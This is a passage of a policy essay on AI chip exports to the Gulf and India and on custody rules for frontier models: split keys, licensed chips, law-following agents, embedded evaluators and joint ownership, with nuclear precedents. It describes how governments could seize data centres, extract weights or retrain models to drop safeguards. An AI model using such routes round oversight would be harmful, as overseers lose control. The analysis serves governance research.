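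Saudi Arabia has had less freedom to buy. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Saudi company Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Humain's agreement with Nvidia covers up to 500 megawatts, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The terms for the whole region may change again, since the Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in mid-November 2026 (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026).

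### What partners offer, and what they could do with the machines

The Gulf's main attraction is electricity. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years for a connection. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are financing a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. The National considers this coordination harder for competitors to copy than the energy itself. But a government that faces so few obstacles to building a data centre would also face few to taking one over.

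Gulf states also have money to invest. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies.

The third attraction is that a deal can draw the partner away from China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and its ambassador says it is "not hedging". Supporters of such deals argue that partners would buy Chinese chips if they were denied American ones. That threat is fairly weak while Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, but it would become more serious if Chinese production grew.

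The most obvious danger is that the host government seizes the data centre. It can send police into a building on its own territory, whatever a contract says. Technical limits on the chips might reduce what it could do with them, but any model weights stored there would also be at risk. The UAE has little reason to do this now, because it would lose future chips and much of its investment. A new ruler or a break with Washington could change that. So far, though, the damage to data centres in the Gulf has come from an outside enemy.

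The government could use AI for repression as a customer, without seizing anything. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. In 2016 Citizen Lab found an attempt to install Pegasus on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist who has been in prison since 2017. In 2019 Reuters revealed that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack dissidents and journalists. OpenAI could refuse to let its models be used for similar work, but refusing would hurt its business because Abu Dhabi is its customer, its host and, through the state-backed fund MGX, one of its investors.

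Victims of surveillance have somewhat more protection in a hybrid regime than in a closed autocracy. After journalists reported in 2021 that Indian opposition politicians and reporters were potential targets of Pegasus spyware, India's Supreme Court appointed a committee to investigate. The committee found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not establish that it was Pegasus, and the chief justice said the government had not cooperated. The inquiry achieved little, but no court in the UAE would have opened one. If India became more autocratic after American companies had built large data centres there, this protection might disappear.

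### A yes-or-no test of regime type

A government with chips or models to offer could simply exclude every autocracy. The nearest American precedent is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It had three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
- More than 100 other countries faced caps, normally about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. They could get more by reaching an agreement with the United States or meeting security standards.
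- China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.

All eighteen allies are democracies on V-Dem's 2025 data, although the administration did not use a democracy score to choose them. But 15 of the 31 countries that V-Dem now classes as liberal democracies were outside the top tier, including Switzerland and Estonia. The caps also covered Poland, a NATO member whose government objected. The European Commission complained that the rule divided the EU's single market.

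The Trump administration announced the framework's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. A single executive rule had been enough to exclude partners on paper, but it lasted only four months. It was withdrawn after a change of government in the United States, which suggests that a list of trusted countries can be less stable than the countries on it.

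A test that admitted only countries V-Dem classifies as democracies would admit Malaysia and exclude neighbouring Indonesia. Both want to attract data centres, and they are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that V-Dem cannot confidently measure the difference between them. Requiring V-Dem's higher category, liberal democracy, would exclude the United States and Britain.

### A graded score

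A graded system would avoid all-or-nothing cutoffs. Suppose a country with a perfect score on the Liberal Democracy Index could buy 100,000 chips a year, and every other country's allowance was proportional to its score. Denmark could buy 88,000, India 26,000 and the UAE 8,000. If India's true score were at the top of V-Dem's uncertainty range instead of the middle, it would lose 3,000 chips to measurement error, not its entire allowance. A country's access would shrink gradually if it became less democratic and grow again if it recovered.

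The score would still arrive late, because V-Dem publishes each year's results the following March. The score also does not cover smuggling or computer security, so a democracy that let chips leak to China could keep a generous allowance. Lowering the allowance would not remove chips already in the country.

If an index determined which countries could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, governments would also have a reason to influence it. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business there, and governments advertised their positions to investors. In 2020 it found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Azerbaijan, and it ended the ranking the next year. V-Dem's scores would be harder to manipulate because it uses several experts per country, but they have never determined who can buy strategic technology.

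### Conditions on specific conduct

The United States removed Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme because Turkey bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, not because of its regime type. By 2019 V-Dem had classed Turkey as an autocracy for several years, yet the United States was still training Turkish pilots to fly the F-35. American officials feared that the S-400, which Turkey had agreed to buy in 2017, would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and the United States announced Turkey's removal five days later.

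The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme quickly but took longer to replace its Turkish suppliers. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving the work. It had planned to stop buying most Turkish parts by March 2020, but some suppliers continued under existing contracts until 2022. Turkey had invested about $1.4 billion in the programme and was due to buy 100 aircraft.

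The United States could withhold Turkey's first jets without asking for anything back, because they were still on American soil. Chips in Abu Dhabi or India would be much harder to recover, so conditions on AI exports have to influence a partner before delivery or be tied to something it still wants afterwards.

The EU's dispute with Hungary shows how hard it is to act against a partner that is already a member. The EU cannot expel a member, but Article 7 of its founding treaty allows it to suspend a government's voting rights once all the other members agree that the government is seriously and persistently violating EU values. The European Parliament began this process against Hungary in September 2018. For years, Poland's nationalist government promised to protect Hungary, and the other governments never got as far as imposing sanctions on Orbán's government.

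The EU had more success withholding money. A law in force since 2021 lets it do so when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary, mainly over corruption and public contracts, and the European Commission held back much more under other rules. By then Orbán had been in office for 12 years, and V-Dem dates the breakdown of Hungarian democracy to 2018.

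The conditions were specific enough for Hungary to meet some of them. In December 2023 the Commission unlocked about €10 billion after Hungary strengthened judicial independence. The decision came the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection, but many members of the European Parliament thought it had given in to blackmail. A partner with a veto can make enforcement harder, and a country hosting a large share of a company's computing power would have a similar advantage.

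On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's opposition Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, and Orbán conceded defeat. Magyar had campaigned against corruption and promised to recover the frozen money. The freeze may therefore have helped him, although voters were also unhappy about high prices and years of weak growth. Hungary is a good example of what Levitsky and Way described, because the opposition won under rules that Orbán's party had written to favour itself.

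V-Dem's scores for 2026 are not due until about March 2027, so a regime test based on its latest data would still exclude Hungary almost a year after the election. Conditions on conduct allow a faster response, because the EU can release money once Hungary has changed the relevant laws and shown that it is applying them. They also suit hybrid regimes better, because leaders there may change before any index reflects it.

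The difficulty is choosing which conduct counts. The reported American terms for the UAE concern China, investment and the security of the chips. G42's nine-month period of free access gives Washington a natural point to ask for more, such as independent audits of how Emirati security agencies use American models. But every shipment before then reduces what the United States can still withhold.

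## Custody arrangements meant to survive a change of regime

Conditions on chip exports restrain a partner only while it wants something from the exporter. They don't restrain the exporter's own government, which already has the companies, data centres and models on its territory. A custody arrangement is the set of legal, physical and technical rules on who can possess, run, change or destroy a frontier system, and it has to restrain the exporter's government too.

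One way to test an arrangement is to ask whether the government holding the system could still use it without anyone else's consent if that government turned authoritarian. The consent has to come from people the new rulers cannot dismiss or arrest, which usually means people in other countries. Use includes running the model, copying it, retraining it to remove its safeguards, and building a successor.

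No frontier model has been through such a change, but nuclear weapons have been through several coups and one collapse of a superpower.

### Nuclear weapons in four upheavals

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects histories of governments that came close to losing control of their arsenals. Sokolski warns that the circumstances differed too much to yield a list of policies. The histories still help show which safeguards worked and which depended on luck.

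In April 1961 France was preparing a nuclear test at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara, when four generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. President Charles de Gaulle ordered the test to go ahead early. One of the plotters, General Maurice Challe, told the site's commander, General Jean Thiry, to wait. Thiry hesitated, unsure of the troops around him, then detonated the device at dawn on 25 April, a few hours after the coup's leaders had given up. It yielded roughly 1 kiloton instead of the planned 6 to 18.

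Tertrais concludes that the device was "never really at risk" and that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge. The rebels would have struggled to use it because the assembly machinery was in a test tower about 50 kilometres from the stores, but much still depended on one officer who had two sets of orders.

The Soviet Union had three portable consoles for authorising a nuclear launch, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday home. The arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov explains that the other two consoles gained full powers once the president's was out of contact, so that the country could still retaliate if an attack killed him. This transfer also took place when Gorbachev's own ministers detained him. He lost control of the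 arsenal for about 73 hours, although it is unclear whether the plotters could have launched anything without a warning of an incoming attack.

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four countries. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads in Ukraine alone. The Kyiv Post says an agreement signed in Minsk gave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a veto over the use of the weapons on their soil. But according to Sokov, their leaders had only a special telephone line to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and could not have stopped him from launching. Ukraine talked about installing equipment to enforce the veto.

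In May 1992 the staff of two storage sites swore allegiance to Ukraine, which gave it physical control of some warheads but not the codes to arm them. The missing codes gave diplomats time to negotiate, but Russian rocket-force experts thought Ukraine could take operational control of the arsenal within nine months. Ukraine's military researchers advised against trying, largely because the country would have needed an expensive industry to maintain the weapons.

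In December 1991, Secretary of State James Baker said the United States wanted the Soviet nuclear weapons under "a single unified authority". He accepted that this authority could make decisions collectively, but all the warheads went to Russia, the last of them in 1996. This kept three more states from becoming nuclear powers. It also left the entire arsenal with a government that V-Dem now classes as an electoral autocracy, and that attacked Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 after promising in 1994 to respect its borders. The settlement handled the transition well, but it did not protect against a later change of regime, because it relied on Russia remaining a safe holder.

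South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons before power changed hands. On 26 February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six completed bombs and a partly built seventh, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. Waldo Stumpf, of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, wrote that the country had fully dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. De Klerk told parliament about the programme only in 1993, a year before the first election open to all races.

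F. W. de Klerk denied that the prospect of a black-led government had influenced his decision to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons. He cited the end of the Cold War and the departure of Cuban troops from Angola, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. South African History Online reports that historians and former officials have linked the timing to the likelihood that the African National Congress would inherit the arsenal. An undemocratic government kept the weapons from a democratic successor, so destroying a system before a transition does not necessarily keep it from the worse of the two governments. South Africa also kept the enriched uranium, about 55 kilograms for each finished bomb, so a later government would not have had to start from nothing.

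The fourth case concerns weapons on an ally's territory. When part of the Turkish army attempted a coup on 15 July 2016, the United States was storing about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base, according to unofficial reports summarised for Congress in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016). A Turkish tanker aircraft from the base refuelled jets that bombed parliament. According to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), the base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum, but they refused, and the authorities later arrested him. The government cut off the base's power for nearly a week.

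Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs. Turkey could surround them and cut off their electricity, but a thief would still have had to get past American guards, open underground vaults and move heavy weapons without the proper equipment. The bombs reportedly also had Permissive Action Links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized arming, according to a description by Woolf that Harvard's Belfer Center quotes.

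### Why a model is harder to lock up than a bomb

A model is useful only while it is running, and a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run it at a practical speed. The weights therefore have to be decrypted whenever anyone uses the model, whereas a nuclear bomb can deter an enemy for decades without leaving its vault.

Model weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and would take about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. When Ukraine sent its shorter-range warheads to Russia in 1992, officials from both countries checked each serial number against the records in Moscow. This kind of check can't account for every copy of a file, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

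A government that lost its last copy of a model's weights could rebuild the model if it still had the chips, the training data and some of the engineers, much as South Africa could have made new bombs from the uranium it kept. Published research and the outputs of other countries' models would help. Deleting the weights would only delay such a government, though perhaps for long enough to matter during a crisis.

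A stolen model needs no maintenance, unlike Ukraine's missiles, but it falls behind as developers elsewhere release better ones. A two-year-old copy might be of little use against a rival with newer systems, though its holder could still use it to read a population's messages as well as on the day of the theft.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Six mechanisms could make it harder for a government acting alone to use a model. All have some precedent, but none yet binds a government that holds a frontier system.

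| Mechanism | In use in some form | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Split keys | Backups of the internet's master naming key | Frontier weights that several governments must unlock together |
| Compute in several countries | Companies' overseas data centres | Shut-off switches in other governments' hands |
| Chips that need permission | Chips that check their own software at start-up | Licences that expire unless an outsider renews them |
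| Law-following models | Models that refuse some harmful requests | A legal duty on government AI to refuse unlawful orders |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testing and voluntary promises of closer access | Evaluators with a legal right to stay and to report abroad |
| Joint ownership | International satellites and physics laboratories | A multinational project to build AGI |

### Splitting the key

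In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to divide a secret key. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each of five parties one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three parties can combine their points to work out the curve, and therefore the key. Many parabolas pass through any two points, so two parties cannot tell which is the right one. Real systems use very large numbers and a type of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key.

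ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, protects the backup of its master key by requiring five of seven trusted people from different countries to cooperate to restore it. For a frontier model, governments, courts or international bodies could fill this role. They would need to create the key jointly, because anyone who created it alone could keep a copy.

A hostile government would probably target the running model rather than try to break the cryptography. It could order the operators to copy the weights while they were decrypted. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip designed to hide data even from the machine's owner, make this harder. But in 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from leading enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. The government might also find a copy that the developer had made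 before the scheme began.

Split keys protect a model in storage much better than one in daily use. They could suit a system that governments want to keep for emergencies or have judged too dangerous to run.

### Machines abroad and chips that need permission

A government cannot send police into a data centre in another country, so spreading compute across several countries limits what it can seize. This protects the computing power better than it protects the model. If every site has a full set of weights, a government that seizes one site can still run the model, though on a smaller scale.

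Developers could instead divide the model so that each country ran only part of it. This would be slow, because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the parts would have to exchange results for each one. If each exchange took a tenth of a second, an answer of 300 tokens would take about 30 seconds longer. That delay might be acceptable for planning or research, but not for defending a network against a fast attack.

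Other governments could also have switches to shut the data centres down. The host could defeat a switch that sends a "stop" message by cutting the cable, so it is safer to make the machines stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, described a version of this called offline licensing. Each licence would let a chip do a limited amount of work, and the chip would check the next licence's digital signature before accepting it.

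There is a commercial precedent further up the supply chain. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

A government that holds licensed chips could tamper with them, use older chips that don't need a licence, or make its own. It might also target the body that issues the licences. If an American company issued them, the scheme could restrain Abu Dhabi but would do little to restrain Washington, which has legal power over the company. For chip licences to pass the test in the United States, foreign parties would need to hold a share of the signing key. American companies would then need foreign approval to run their own machines, which Congress would be very unlikely to accept today.

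### Models that refuse and people who watch

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about "AI henchmen" that are loyal to a client but indifferent to legal limits. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. They see a particularly strong case for requiring AI agents used by governments to obey the law. Such an agent would refuse a request to arrest an opposition leader without a warrant.

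AI agents that refuse illegal orders could replace some of the protection lost when machines take over from soldiers and officials. This safeguard works best against a sudden and clearly illegal order. Orbán and other elected leaders have often changed the law first, and an agent that followed the new law would help them enforce it. Telling the agent to put the constitution above ordinary statutes would not help much once the government had packed the court that interprets the constitution.

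A government that holds the weights of a model trained to follow the law could retrain it to stop refusing illegal orders, hide an order's purpose by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks, or use another model. The training therefore needs backing from a mechanism that prevents the government from changing the model on its own, such as requiring several parties to sign any new version before the machines will run it. Tests would have to look for hidden loyalties as well as ordinary disobedience.

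Forethought argues in its work on coups that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but not those that no single party has the technical ability to switch off. It also recommends protecting models from their developers' senior executives, who could otherwise give themselves access to a version without restrictions.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei called for could also help with custody by noticing if someone copied the weights, removed a safeguard or started a secret training run. They would be much more useful if they could report directly to parties abroad, since a captured government could suppress a report to its own regulator.

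A government can respond to outside evaluators by expelling them, classifying the project or showing them a different model. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The expulsion gave other countries almost four years' warning, but they failed to prevent the test. With AI, a government could copy the weights before the evaluators had left the building. The evaluators' warning would then mainly help outsiders decide whether to withhold what they still controlled, such as chip licences, spare parts and their shares of a key.

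### Joint ownership and the votes behind it

Joint ownership would combine several of these mechanisms. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan, which its author presents as unfinished work. The plan follows the model of Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or CERN because AGI will probably have mostly commercial uses.

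The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Each founder would have part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have kill switches. The stated purpose of the split weights and kill switches is to guard against an attempt by the United States to take over.

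American consent is the hardest part to get, so the plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the shares. The other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that cooperated, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes.

With 52 per cent, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or choosing which rules a model should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the plan's draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds of votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and shares without votes did not count towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could amend the treaty alone. To protect the founders,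 any final treaty would have to require their separate agreement too.

A government that ignored the treaty could still seize the data centres on its own soil and order the contractor to cooperate. Doing so would seriously endanger its supply of future chips, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply equipment or parts that chipmakers need. That risk could deter a seizure but not physically prevent one, and the deterrent would be weakest if the rulers thought the seized models were powerful enough to make future chips unnecessary.

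Forethought concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and that having more participants could make secrets harder to keep. Still, the history of Intelsat suggests that a dominant founder will sometimes accept a smaller role. Intelsat's American member began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. By then, however, the United States already had the satellite network it wanted, and sharing control of it carried little military risk.

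### Three keys out of five

The benefit of sharing control is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose five democracies each have a share of a key, any three can unlock the model, and each has a 9.5 per cent chance of breaking down within 20 years, which is what a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent implies. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least three break down is:

10 × 0.095³ × 0.905² + 5 × 0.095⁴ × 0.905 + 0.095⁵ ≈ 0.0074

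The chance that three of the democracies break down during the period is about 0.7 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for a single democracy holding the model. The 0.7 per cent figure slightly overstates the chance that three would be autocracies at the same time, because it includes countries that break down and later recover.

The table shows what happens with other thresholds. The last column matters because governments that have broken down might also refuse to let the others use the model.

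| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that broken-down parties could unlock it alone | Refusals needed to block use | Chance that broken-down parties could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 4 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 2 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 39% |

Requiring three keys balances the two dangers. A group that feared misuse much more than paralysis would choose four or five.

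Democracies do not break down independently, though. For example, there might be a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide crisis in which each country has a 50 per cent risk of breaking down, and a 5 per cent risk for each country otherwise. The average risk for one country would still be 9.5 per cent, but the chance that at least three of the five fail would rise to about 5.1 per cent, seven times the earlier figure. If all five could only fail together, splitting the key would give no protection. Parties in different regions, with different allies and different media, would be better than five close partners, although they would also find it harder to agree.

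Copying raises the risk even more. If one country hosts the running model and could extract the weights, the risk is that country's 9.5 per cent, however many keys the system requires. If all five host it and each could keep a copy, the chance that at least one autocracy gets the model is 39 per cent. A badly designed shared system can therefore be about four times as risky as leaving the model with one democracy. The 0.7 per cent figure applies only if nobody can get a usable copy without three keys, and no existing technology can guarantee that for a model in regular use.

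The numbers also leave out governments that remain democratic but agree to do something harmful. For example, three elected governments could unlock a model to spy on the citizens of a fourth country, who can't vote in any of the three.

### What a veto costs

Nuclear planners face what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" problem. A weapon should always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise, but measures that help with one goal usually hurt the other. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted American Thor missiles that could launch only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key, so either government could prevent a launch. The shared veto was tolerable partly because both countries hoped never to use the missiles.

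A frontier model might have to defend hospitals and power stations every day. If a swarm of agents attacked at night and two of the five parties had doubts, the other three would all have to approve the defence within minutes, and one missing official would stop it. The two might have honest reasons, such as a fear that the model would spread the damage, or they might be holding out for a concession on something else.

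The parties could give permission in advance, for instance by unlocking the model for defensive work for 30 days at a time. A government that turned against the others could then misuse it for up to 30 days. Shorter periods would reduce this risk but cause more interruptions. The parties could also keep a weaker defensive model always available and require three keys for the most capable one.

Automatically passing an unreachable party's share to someone else would be dangerous, because a hostile government could cut that party's communications and wait, much as the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup did with Gorbachev. Counting silence as a refusal would be safer, even though a broken cable could then block a legitimate use.

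### Who could lawfully change the rules?

Lasting limits bind good governments as well as bad ones. The people who write the limits may misjudge the danger, choose the wrong parties or ban uses that turn out to save lives. An elected government can also object that it has a mandate from today's voters, while the rules reflect the views of officials who left office years ago.

If an authoritarian government helped to write the custody rules for a model, a requirement for a two-thirds vote to change them could keep those rules in place after the government had gone. In Hungary, Orbán's party put many of its policies into laws that only two-thirds of parliament could change. Péter Magyar was able to revise them because he won a two-thirds majority in 2026. With 60 per cent of the seats, he would have had a clear majority but been unable to undo them.

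The objection is strong against rules that nobody can change, but weaker against rules that one government cannot change alone. The British parliament can repeal any law an earlier parliament passed, so a British statute alone could never provide a lasting limit. If Britain agreed to give foreign parties shares of the key to a model, parliament could still withdraw from the agreement, but it could not make the other parties unlock the model afterwards. Voters would lose some control over a model their country had agreed to share, but not over their own laws.

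The parties could require four of the five to agree to any amendment, each through its own constitutional procedure. On the earlier figures, the chance that enough governments would break down to rewrite the rules without the others would be about 0.04 per cent, if the risks were independent. A delay would add some protection against a temporary majority. Sweden, for example, changes its constitution only if parliament votes for the change twice, with a general election between the votes. Because AI changes every few months, a similar delay might be reasonable for rules about who has the keys but far too long for a list of permitted uses.

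The rules could also make it easier to tighten restrictions than to loosen them. For example, any two parties might be able to suspend a use for a month, while permanently ending a safeguard would require four. A hostile party with one ally could abuse the power to suspend, so the same pair should need a third party's agreement to renew a suspension.

Forethought's draft treaty is temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expiry date lets later governments correct mistakes, but the parties need to decide in advance what happens if they cannot agree on a replacement. If the locks opened at expiry, a government that wanted sole control would only have to stall the talks. If the project had to delete the weights at expiry, any member that preferred no shared system could stall to get them deleted.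 Keeping the old rules in force until four parties approve new ones would avoid both problems, though it would let two parties preserve a bad arrangement for years.
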